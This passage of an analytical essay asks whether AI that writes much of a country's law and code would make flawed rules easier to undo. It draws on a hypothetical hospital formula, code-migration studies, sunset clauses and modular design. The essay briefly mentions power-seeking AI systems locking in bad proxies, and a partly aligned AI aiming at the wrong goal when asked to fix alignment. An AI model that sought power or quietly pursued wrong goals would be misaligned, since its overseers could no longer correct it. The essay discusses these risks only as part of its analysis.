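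They could discover this because the hospital had recorded both spending and illness. Even if hospitals kept equally good records of waits for operations, nobody could force a change to the funding formula, as Amato's lawyers did in their case, because the formula is lawful. The researchers would have to persuade the minister and every other veto player. The three scandals may also make correction look more common than it is, since they became famous only because somebody exposed them.

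## Whether capable AI would make entrenched flaws easier to undo

The scenario requires AI good enough to write much of a country's law and software. Such AI could presumably also read the resulting tangle, explain it to people and rewrite it. This is the most serious objection to the argument, and it affects all five premises.

1. AI writes much of the law and code. The objection accepts this, but adds that AI can read all of it too, which no human staff could do.
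2. Reviewers miss the flaw. Before adopting the hospital formula, the ministry could ask a model to list every way a hospital could earn the bonus without treating anyone sooner.
3. Removal becomes costly. AI could find the billing systems and contracts that depend on the formula and draft new versions of them.
4. Those in power leave the flaw alone. A minister who can get a clear explanation and a finished replacement within a day has fewer reasons to settle for a small adjustment.
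5. The flaw lasts indefinitely. To do so, it must survive every future improvement in the tools. If removal costs five times what it is worth, and the cost falls by 20 percent a year, removal becomes worthwhile within eight years.

### The debate over Christiano's post

Carl Shulman, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, raised this objection in the comments on Christiano's 2019 post. Christiano had written there that he expected people to solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they failed, he thought they would probably still avoid the most overt disasters for a long time and would have AI systems to help defend them against other AI systems. That would leave a middle period in which AI mostly behaves well but pursues poor proxies.

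Shulman called such intermediate scenarios, in which the world is full of entrenched but harmless-looking mistakes, "unstable". He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to make better-aligned AI, and would together reverse most of the damage, such as Facebook's pursuit of clicks. If they had lost the power to do that, they would go on to lose nearly all control over the future.

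Another commenter agreed about the extremes but argued that a somewhat aligned system might aim at the wrong thing when people asked it to fix alignment. Such a system would help most if people could check its solutions, but then supervising AI would have been fairly easy anyway. A third commenter thought people would use AI to improve their own reasoning, whereas Christiano's story assumes that human reasoning will stay about as good as it is now.

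Christiano's later view is closer to Shulman's. He wrote that power-seeking AI systems are the main way the problem of bad proxies gets locked in. The scenario here excludes such systems, so his story gives little support to the claim that the scenario's flaws would be permanent.

Shulman's example is also weak because the main obstacle to changing Facebook's feed has been profit, not a lack of tools. Better tools would help a company correct its feed if it wanted to, but they would be equally useful for keeping people scrolling.

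Rohin Shah gave a reason for optimism in the comments on Clarke's post. He expects *modularity*, the division of a system into parts with limited connections, to remain a key principle of AI systems. Organizations of roughly human-level AI would still need to divide up their work, so people might understand them about as well as they understand today's organizations. He also expects AI systems to communicate in ordinary language, as the agent teams in the previous section do.

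Another commenter replied that people can ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page, but can't easily learn why an algorithm chose a post. Clarke added that AI organizations might divide work differently from human ones, and that competition could favor designs that people find harder to follow. Shah agreed and called the case for modularity "not a particularly strong argument".

A LessWrong user named grue_slinky doubted that people would follow a bad proxy for long. In grue_slinky's view, people try a new method on everything, soon notice where it fails, and stop. For example, the mathematician George Dantzig, who invented a method for solving optimization problems in the 1940s, once used it to plan his diet. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more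 attempts he gave up and ate sensibly. In the same critique, grue_slinky also saw no sign of Christiano's scenario by the end of the 2010s, and asked why Christiano had singled out ease of measurement from the many things that machine learning needs.

One reply was that the scenario applies only once AI runs most of the economy, perhaps over 90 percent of it. Another was that Dantzig could read the menu before eating anything, but more autonomous systems may act before anyone notices a mistake. The hospital formula also looks reasonable, unlike the vinegar, which was obviously absurd.

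### Code migrations at Google and Bloomberg

Technology companies have tested the claim about how much work it takes to remove entrenched flaws. They regularly carry out *migrations*, in which engineers move many programs from one tool or format to another.

Some records at Google had 32-bit identification numbers, which stop at about 2.1 billion, so a growing system could run out of them. Converting one such identifier to 64 bits by hand had taken about two years. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes how three developers worked on 39 of these migrations over twelve months with a language model. The model made 69 percent of the 93,574 edits, and the developers estimated that it halved the total time.

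Google could do this partly because it keeps its code in one place and has an index of which parts refer to which. A health ministry has no such index of insurers' contracts. Google's software followed references up to five steps away from each identifier, but some dependencies are still easy to miss. For example, a line of code might read the top bit of a 32-bit number to learn when a product was made. After the change to 64 bits, the line still runs but reads the wrong bit. The developers relied on tests, and sometimes a slow rollout, to catch what the search had missed.

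Bloomberg, the financial data company, keeps its code in thousands of separate repositories owned by different teams. In *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg*, Corchero, Williams and colleagues (2026) used AI to generate 2,333 pull requests for two migrations that were useful but not urgent. They checked the outcome of each request at least two months after opening it.

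| | Build files for C++ programs | Packaging of Python programs |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 2,039 | 294 |
| Merged | 34.2% | 10.5% |
| Rejected | 8.1% | 21.8% |
| No decision | 57.7% | 67.7% |

Most of the proposed changes got no answer. Corchero and colleagues conclude that generating the changes was the easy part, and that the main obstacle was the work each team had to do to review, test and deploy them. The C++ changes probably did better because software had already compiled and tested them. A Python change could pass every automatic check and still fail when the team ran the program, so the team bore the risk. The C++ project also started earlier and had a part-time engineer to support reviews.

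The team estimated that the merged changes still saved well over a thousand days of work. The owners of 51 Python repositories rejected the AI's version, but in 34 of those repositories they later did the migration themselves, reusing most of the AI's changes in 14. Bloomberg also completes urgent migrations when it sets a deadline and coordinates them centrally. This migration had no deadline, each team took on work and risk, and the benefits were small and spread over many years. A minister deciding whether to replace an old funding formula is in much the same position.

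AI also has more trouble with larger and more connected programs. Corchero and colleagues cite a benchmark where the pass rate fell from 91.3 percent for repositories under 10,000 lines to 15.3 percent for those over 50,000. *DepWareTrans* (2026) found that failures came mainly from inconsistencies between files that depend on each other rather than errors within a file. *CodeMeepo* (2026) describes the "silently unfinished port", a translated program that looks complete but lacks some required behavior. Newer models will probably improve on these results, but an unfinished conversion that passes its tests would be a serious problem for a payment system.

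### Old government systems and old rules

Governments have aging code and fewer programmers to maintain it. In *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test*, Smith (2026) reports that OpenAI's recent models are much better at handling the old languages COBOL and Fortran. But preserving an old program's business rules and exact arithmetic is still harder than translating it. In *COBOL still runs critical business systems*, Nordqvist (2026) attributes COBOL's survival in public administration to the decades of rules and data links around it.

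AI may help sooner by explaining old systems. Croatia's public IT provider, APIS IT, had programs from the early 1990s with little or no documentation. *Unravelling the past, rebuilding the future, with Bob* (IBM, 2026) reports that IBM's AI tool documented them ten times faster, and that operators confirmed the results were accurate. IBM sells the tool, so this is weak evidence of its typical performance. But if the claim is roughly right, AI can restore some of the knowledge that agencies lose when their programmers retire.

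Governments also use AI to look for rules to repeal, as in Virginia's scan of its regulations. Such a search works best on obsolete or redundant rules, because nobody will miss them. It is less well suited to entrenched rules, which many people use every day. A target for how much to cut, such as Virginia's, also favors easy deletions, so an agency could meet it without touching a harmful formula.

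### A proof cut from 17 million lines to 76,000

In November 2026, AI rewrote far more tangled code within days. The code was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. The mathematician Levent Alpöge had found the proof with Anthropic's Claude and released it on November 20. It had about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Only one of its more than 175,000 files contained explanatory comments, according to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*.

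Volunteers first tried to shrink the proof by deleting unused code, but Jay reports that this could remove only about 8 percent and that the trimmed version never compiled. On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a complete rewrite of about 76,000 lines, along with a more readable edition of about 300,000. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the rewrite proved exactly the same theorems, and it had passed all of his checks by the next day.

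This is strong evidence that AI can replace machine-written work that hardly anyone understands. Explaining the work to people took longer. Rubinstein wrote a guide to the original proof with the help of three AI systems. The guide's second version, from November 22, was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

The rewrite was also easier than a legal reform because its goal was fixed and a machine could check whether the result met it. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the original proof was checked. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Lean's mathematical library, where experts had examined it. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved that exact statement, and several others checked the proof itself. Sernau's team could therefore change everything except the statements of the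 theorems and find out within hours whether the new proof was valid. They also needed nobody's consent to replace the old version, and no company had written contracts based on it.

A law has no separate statement of its purpose precise enough for a computer to check the law against. The hospital formula's preamble calls for timely care, but only the formula is exact. Suppose an AI system rewrote the formula in half the space, and software confirmed that every hospital would receive the same payments as before. The rewrite would pass the test and preserve the wrong objective. The Bloomberg migrations were also meant to keep the programs' behavior the same. This evidence is mainly about how easily people can replace a text, with very little on whether they will notice what the text should have rewarded.

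### Shared mistakes and faster building

Models that repair a text may share the flaw of the model that wrote it, since different models often make the same mistakes. A model that would also define waiting time as the wait for a first appointment would leave that definition unchanged. Lean's users reduce a similar risk by running several checkers written by different people. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that the hope is for a bug in one checker to be absent from the others. AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and after a brief spike in the number found, developers built checkers that they could prove correct. So AI can expose faults in the tools people use to check its work, at least when everyone agrees on what counts as a fault.

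Cheaper software also makes it cheaper to build systems that depend on a flaw. In the earlier example, each conversion cost 2 million dollars, and replacement stopped being worthwhile at 100 dependent systems, in the ninth year. Suppose 1.2 million dollars of that conversion cost goes to writing software and the rest to testing, training and new contracts. If AI cuts the software cost by 90 percent, a conversion costs 0.92 million dollars and the limit rises to about 217 systems. Even if the software were free, the limit would rise only to 250, because people would still have to do the other work.

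The ministry gains time only if people add fewer than about 26 new systems a year, slightly more than double the old rate of 12. At the old rate, they would take 18 years to reach the new limit. At 30 a year, they would pass it in the eighth year, sooner than they passed the old one. Demirer and colleagues measured a rise in software releases far smaller than a doubling, so for now the ministry would probably gain time. That could change if AI agents began to release and connect software with little human help.

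Making rules easier to rewrite also doesn't change who must agree to a revision. Anyone with a veto can still refuse, and insurers can use the same AI tools to produce arguments for keeping the formula.

### Resistance to a flaw that few people can see

Jedlička argues that people would fight back, and directs this objection mainly at Kulveit and colleagues and at the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who describes many smaller AI harms building up to a collapse. Jedlička thinks both accounts leave out several social processes.

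People respond to what they believe is happening, so a false rumor that a bank is failing can make it fail. In the same way, a widely believed warning about AI could lead people to prevent what it predicts. Organized conflict could change the outcome too. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers demanded limits on AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects workers and companies that depend on AI to form a bloc to defend it. This conflict could lead to restrictions on AI, but it could also strengthen existing arrangements if the opponents lost.

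These processes make it hard to believe that a society would quietly accept mass unemployment or obvious misrule. They apply less well to the hospital formula, because ministers, hospitals and voters all see falling waits as a success. Jedlička concedes that some risks become clear only once they are deeply entrenched, as happened with fossil fuels, and warns that escaping past traps does not guarantee escaping the next one.

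AI could help most by making such a flaw visible. Suppose software screens 1,000 government rules for excess deaths, and ten of the rules each cause 50 deaths a year on top of an expected 500, as the hospital formula did in the previous section. The software flags a rule when a death count that high would occur by chance at most one time in twenty. After one year, it would flag about seven of the ten harmful rules, along with about 50 harmless ones. With four years of data and a much stricter threshold, it could flag about nine of the ten and only one or two harmless rules. Few governments could afford to pay people to check every rule this way, but AI could do it cheaply.

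The calculation assumes that analysts know how many deaths to expect without the rule, which is hard to estimate if every hospital in the country uses the same formula. Comparisons with other countries would help unless those countries used the same definition of waiting time. Jedlička expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI in different ways and at different speeds, which would make a shared definition less likely.

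## Designing laws, software and organizations that can be undone

AI tools may make a flawed formula easier to remove, but the ministry can also prepare for its removal on the day it adopts the formula, before anyone has built on it. Lawyers and engineers know several ways to do this, most of them older than AI. These methods address different causes of entrenchment, so a design that overcomes inertia may not help when someone profits from the flaw.

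### Laws that expire

In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)*, Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another and concluded that every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years" (reprinted in Journal of the American Revolution's *Jefferson and Madison Letters*, 2025). He had calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any time would die within that time. He wrote that a law with a limited term is easier to manage than one that must be repealed, because factions, bribery and the many checks on any bill get in the way of repeal.

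A *sunset clause* ends a law or an agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Inaction or a veto then ends the rule instead of preserving it. In the earlier example, three veto players could lower the share of hospital funding tied to waiting times from 10 percent only to 6 percent. If the bonus had a sunset clause, the share would fall to 0 unless all three agreed to renew it, and the health minister, who wants 0, would refuse.

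Texas has applied sunset clauses to its state agencies since 1977. A commission reviews each agency before its sunset date, and the legislature must then pass a bill to keep it. If the bill fails, the agency may continue its business for up to a year, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025).

The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. Texas abolished 42 agencies and programs completely, and abolished another 54 but moved or merged their work. So about 7 percent of reviews ended an agency or program completely. An agency that faced that risk every 12 years, the usual interval, would have an even chance of lasting about 115 years. The risk is higher for agencies that can expire, because the 603 reviews include reviews of bodies that can't. The commission's *Compliance Report* (2025) notes that nine of the 12 bodies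 in the latest round were not subject to abolition.

Revision is a much more common result. Texas regulated alcohol under laws that had hardly changed since 1935, until a review in 2018 and 2019 cut the number of licenses and permits from 75 to 36. This is fairly good evidence that a scheduled review can change old rules under which an industry has developed, although the sunset process had existed for four decades by then. Another review found that the state's parole board did not consistently collect the data it needed for its decisions, and the legislature ordered it to do so. The hospital formula had a similar gap, since nobody had to record how long patients waited for operations.

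The commission estimates that Texas gains $17 for every dollar it spends on the process, but it is judging its own work. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative research group, has complained that special interests use the process to expand government. It blames the "must pass" status of bills that renew agencies. Legislators can't easily reject a bill that keeps an essential agency open, so lobbyists have reason to attach their own proposals to it.

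#### When too many people need the renewal

Congress set the US tax cuts of 2001 to expire in 2010 because Senate rules let a simple majority pass certain budget bills only if they don't add to deficits after a set period. When the date came, the economy was weak and nearly every taxpayer faced an increase. Congress extended the cuts for two years, and in January 2013 it made most of them permanent, except for people with the highest incomes. Most of the 2017 tax law's cuts for individuals were due to end after 2025, and in July 2025 Congress made most of those permanent too.

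An expiry date protects people from a bad rule only while they can manage without the rule. Once families have planned around a tax rate, or hospitals around a formula, a lapse would do immediate harm, and even critics may vote to renew. In 2017 a dispute over unrelated bills held up the renewal of the Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's doctors, and the governor had to call a special session to keep it open. After a few renewals, people plan as if the rule were permanent.

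Legal scholars disagree about temporary laws. Jacob Gersen argued in 2007 that they suit problems that legislators expect to learn a lot about soon. Rebecca Kysar has argued that expiring tax provisions let politicians collect support from the same lobbyists at every renewal. For example, Congress created a temporary tax credit for research in 1981 and extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015.

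The length of the term can determine whether replacement is still worthwhile when the term ends. In the earlier calculation, replacing the hospital formula stopped being worthwhile in the ninth year, when the cost passed 200 million dollars. A five-year term would end with 60 dependent systems and a replacement cost of 120 million dollars, which is below that limit. The cost would be above it after a ten-year term, at 240 million, and after Jefferson's 19 years, at 456 million.

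### Parts that people can replace separately

A rule is easier to correct if its parts are loosely coupled, so that officials can replace the faulty part and keep the rest. In *Design Rules* (2000), Kim Clark and Carliss Baldwin tried to calculate the value of dividing a design into such parts. They treated a new design as an option, because designers can always keep the old one.

*Explaining the Vertical-to-Horizontal Transition in the Computer Industry* (Baldwin, 2017) gives the example of a computer with four parts. A new version of each part is equally likely to be worth $20 more or $20 less than the old one. If the parts can't be separated, designers have to accept or reject all four new versions together, so two improvements and two failures leave them with no gain. If the parts can be separated, designers keep only the two improvements and gain $40. Across all possible outcomes, the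 average gain is $40 with separable parts and $15 with inseparable ones.

*The Valuation of Modular Projects* (Rodrigues and Armada, 2005) lists the assumptions from Baldwin and Clark's model under which larger designs follow a simple rule. Each module's value is normally distributed and independent of the others, each module's variance is proportional to its size, and dividing the design doesn't change its total variance. Suppose designers make one new version of each module and keep it only if it is better than the old one.

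1. Call the standard deviation of the whole design's value σ. One attempt at an undivided design is worth 0.4σ on average, because designers reject the bad half of the possible outcomes.
2. Dividing the design into M equal modules gives each a standard deviation of σ/√M, so each attempt is worth 0.4σ/√M.
3. All M modules together are worth M times that, or 0.4σ√M.

The option's value therefore grows with the square root of the number of modules, so it is five times as high with 25 modules as with one. *From Manufacturing to Design* (2007) reports a larger result from Baldwin and Clark, a 25-fold increase for 25 modules. The same arithmetic gives roughly a 25-fold increase if designers try 25 versions of each module and keep the best, since the best of 25 draws averages almost five times 0.4σ/√M.

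If one AI model drafts all the modules, they may share its mistakes and turn out good or bad together, which would break the assumption of independence. The table shows how much this matters when each module gets one attempt.

| Number of modules | Option value if modules are independent | Option value if their correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
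| 100 | 10.0 | 1.4 |

Rodrigues and Armada find no reason to divide a design into perfectly correlated modules of equal risk unless the modules are cheaper or more valuable for some other reason. The calculation also assumes that designers can tell whether a new module is better. Officials who judged the hospital bonus by waits for first appointments would have kept it, no matter how well they had separated it from everything else.

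Dividing a design costs money too. Gamba and Fusari (2009), in *Valuing modularity as a real option*, point out that more modules usually need more rules and interfaces. Suppose the option to improve an undivided formula is worth 10 million dollars, and dividing it costs 2 million per module. With six independent modules, the options to improve them would be worth about 24.5 million in total and cost 12 million, leaving 12.5 million, slightly more than the undivided formula. With twenty-five, the options would be worth 50 million and cost 50 million, leaving no net value.

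Dividing a system in the wrong place can be worse than not dividing it at all. Baldwin warns that a system may fail if designers divide it before they understand how its parts affect each other. IBM nearly failed in the 1960s while developing System/360, its first fully modular line of computers. The simulations in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* suggest that designers who divide a system too finely keep changing it without improving it, while those who divide it too little settle early on a poor design. A ministry could divide its work too finely if one team set the bonus for appointments and another set the bonus for operations. Both bonuses would be meant to attract the same surgeons, so each team would keep raising its own to undo the other's last change.

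### Ways to leave

Exit rights let one user leave an arrangement without waiting for everyone else to agree. They mainly reduce dependence on a supplier. Since 2018, European data protection law has let people obtain much of the personal data they have given a company in a machine-readable format and pass it to a competitor. But someone who moves their photos from Instagram to another service can't move their friends there too, so data portability does little to reduce network effects.

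The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers companies and public bodies that rent computing from cloud providers. A customer has to give at most two months' notice to leave, and the provider normally has 30 days to help complete the move. Providers may charge only what the switch costs them, and from January 12, 2027, they may charge nothing. The rules are too new to show how many customers will leave. Nottingham (2024), in *Modularity*, notes that most of the internet's interoperability arose voluntarily, so governments have little experience of requiring it. Even when the transfer is free, customers must still pay to retrain staff and rewrite any software built around one provider's special features.

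Some buyers keep a second supplier from the start. When IBM chose an Intel processor for its personal computer, it insisted that another company be able to make the chip, which helped bring AMD into the business. The buyer has to place smaller orders with each supplier and do more testing. The protection would be weaker for AI drafting, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

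An organization can also keep the ability to work without the system. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars, years after dropping the course, partly because an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation. This was easy because people elsewhere still had the skill. A health ministry could have its analysts write one formula a year without AI, but that would take time from other work, and a busy ministry would be tempted to cancel the exercise.

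All these measures work better against a bad supplier than against a bad rule. If a hospital switches billing companies, the new company's software will still stop the clock at the first appointment, because the rule requires it.

### Changes made for practice

People can also lose the ability to change a system when that ability goes unused for a long time. GREASE addresses this problem on the internet by keeping new features from failing on old equipment. A server that wrongly rejects unfamiliar features works normally until a browser offers one, so the fault can spread unnoticed. *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (Benjamin, 2020) compares the result to a joint that has rusted shut.

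Under GREASE, browsers add meaningless entries from a reserved set to the features they list when connecting. Correct servers ignore them. A faulty server fails at once, while few people depend on it and its maker can still repair it easily. Browsers should pick the entries at random, so that programmers learn to make servers ignore every unfamiliar entry rather than just one known value.

But too much randomness can hide the fault. If a server failed only when the entry was in one of ten positions, and the browser chose a new position for every attempt, an automatic retry would usually succeed. Users would see an error about once in a hundred connections and might never report it. Benjamin therefore suggests that browsers keep the positions fixed for a while, such as one software release. They also shouldn't retry with GREASE switched off, because that would let the faulty server keep working.

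GREASE adds almost no overhead, but it tests only whether equipment ignores unknown values, not whether it would handle a real new feature. A manufacturer could also cheat by accepting the reserved values and rejecting all other unknown ones, so the specification scatters the reserved values and forbids treating them specially.

Rollback drills apply the same idea to whole systems. Engineers return to an earlier version, or restore a backup, to find out whether they still can. In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts code, accidentally deleted live data, and the company found that none of its five backup methods had worked properly. It lost about six hours of customers' data. A drill would probably have exposed the problem before the accident. Netflix goes further and uses a program called Chaos Monkey to shut down servers at random during working hours, so that engineers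 build services that can keep running when a server fails. Such drills occasionally disrupt service, and hospitals can tolerate less disruption than a video service can.

Scheduled reviews give legislators similar practice, but people may learn to treat them as a formality or a danger. New York asks its voters every 20 years whether to hold a convention to revise the state constitution. In 2017 about 83 percent voted no. Public employees' unions had campaigned against a convention, partly because it might have removed the constitution's protection of their members' pensions.

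### Records of purpose and authorship

A reviewer needs to know a rule's purpose to judge whether the rule has missed it. A useful record would state the result the drafters wanted, the evidence that could show they had failed, and the alternatives they rejected. It would also identify which definitions and thresholds an AI system supplied and include the prompts. This would help preserve the information a minister needs to have real authority rather than only formal authority.

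The best evidence for keeping such records comes from Kingsland, where a reporter used saved sessions to trace a set of fees to ChatGPT. A record can also preserve the reason for a compromise, for example that the payment per hospital bed won rural votes.

The main burden is time, for drafters who must explain their choices and for reviewers who must read the explanations. The main danger is that a record may contain nothing useful. The phrase "timely care" in a preamble would not expose the hospital formula's mistake, and neither would a fluent justification that the AI system wrote afterwards. Evidence of failure must come from something the rule doesn't reward, such as waits for operations. Otherwise, officials will find only that the formula improved what it rewards.

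### Commitments that are valuable because they last

A law can be too easy to reverse. Someone who pays into a pension for 30 years needs the promised benefits to survive many changes of government. If the chance of repeal were 3 percent a year, the promise would have only a 40 percent chance of lasting 30 years. At 0.3 percent a year, it would have a 91 percent chance. Workers who expected repeal would save less through the scheme or refuse to pay for it. Rights also need to be hard to repeal, because they protect people whom a majority may at some point want to harm.

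James Madison raised this kind of objection with Jefferson. In the Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, the law professor Ilan Wurman summarizes Madison's view that improvements made by the dead, including a constitution, create a debt for the living who benefit from them. Madison also feared that regular expiry would put property rights in doubt and discourage people from working and investing for the long term.

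Designs for reversal make good rules easier to undo as well as bad ones. The veto that ends a harmful hospital bonus would also end a helpful one. In 1994 Congress banned the manufacture of many semiautomatic weapons for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 without its opponents having to win a vote to repeal it. Whether that counts as a success for sunset clauses depends on one's view of the ban.

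This is a strong objection to making everything easy to undo, but it applies much less to measures than to promises. In 1972 Congress linked Social Security pensions to inflation with a formula that in effect counted inflation twice for future retirees. Under that formula, some people would eventually have received more in retirement than they had earned at work. Congress corrected the formula in 1977 but kept the promise of a pension. It left older retirees' benefits unchanged and phased in the correction for people born from 1917 to 1921, some of whom complained about their smaller pensions for decades. A health ministry could likewise make a right to timely care very hard to repeal but keep the definition of waiting time easy to amend.

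Legislatures can also slow a repeal without blocking it. Sweden changes its constitution by passing the same text twice with a general election in between. Under this rule, a temporary majority can't remove a right on its own, but people who remain convinced that a provision is wrong can still correct it within a few years.

### The hospital formula again

The ministry could have planned for reversal when it adopted the formula by making the base payment permanent and giving only the waiting-time bonus a five-year term. The minister could then have let the bonus lapse without forcing hospitals to close. If the whole formula had an expiry date, the ministry would have to renew it to keep hospitals open, whatever the evidence showed.

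The ministry would also keep the definition of waiting time separate from the appointment categories that billing systems use. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002) lists a module's "visibility", or how much other modules depend on it, as one of the factors that determine its option value. Many systems depend on the appointment categories, but fewer need to depend on the rule for stopping the clock. If only 10 of the 60 dependent systems used that rule after five years, changing it would cost 20 million dollars instead of 120 million.

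Like GREASE, each year's list could include a few meaningless categories. A billing program that rejected them would fail a harmless test, and its maker would have to repair it before the ministry needed a real new category. The record of purpose would include the formula's aim, which is to get seriously ill patients treated sooner, and the AI system's choice to stop counting the wait at the first appointment. It would also include a requirement that hospitals report waits for treatment as well.

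Paying half of the hospitals under a different formula for the first five years would be the most informative step. In the earlier example, the bonus raised expected deaths among seriously ill patients from 500 to 550 a year. With half of those patients under each formula, reviewers could expect about 1,375 deaths under the bonus over five years and 1,250 under the alternative. Chance would typically shift that difference by about 50, so reviewers would probably notice a gap of 125. They would notice longer waits for operations sooner.

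Running two formulas would cost more, and the comparison would work only if hospitals didn't move patients from one formula to the other. The ministry might also prefer to run a small trial before adopting either formula. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, finds that when people expect very rapid progress, a design may need to be more modular to justify full use instead of a pilot, because a pilot leaves them free to choose something better later.

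Billing firms that profited from the bonus could still lobby for its renewal, and none of these designs would stop the minister from agreeing. But the minister would have to sign the renewal when five years of figures on waiting times for operations were already public.
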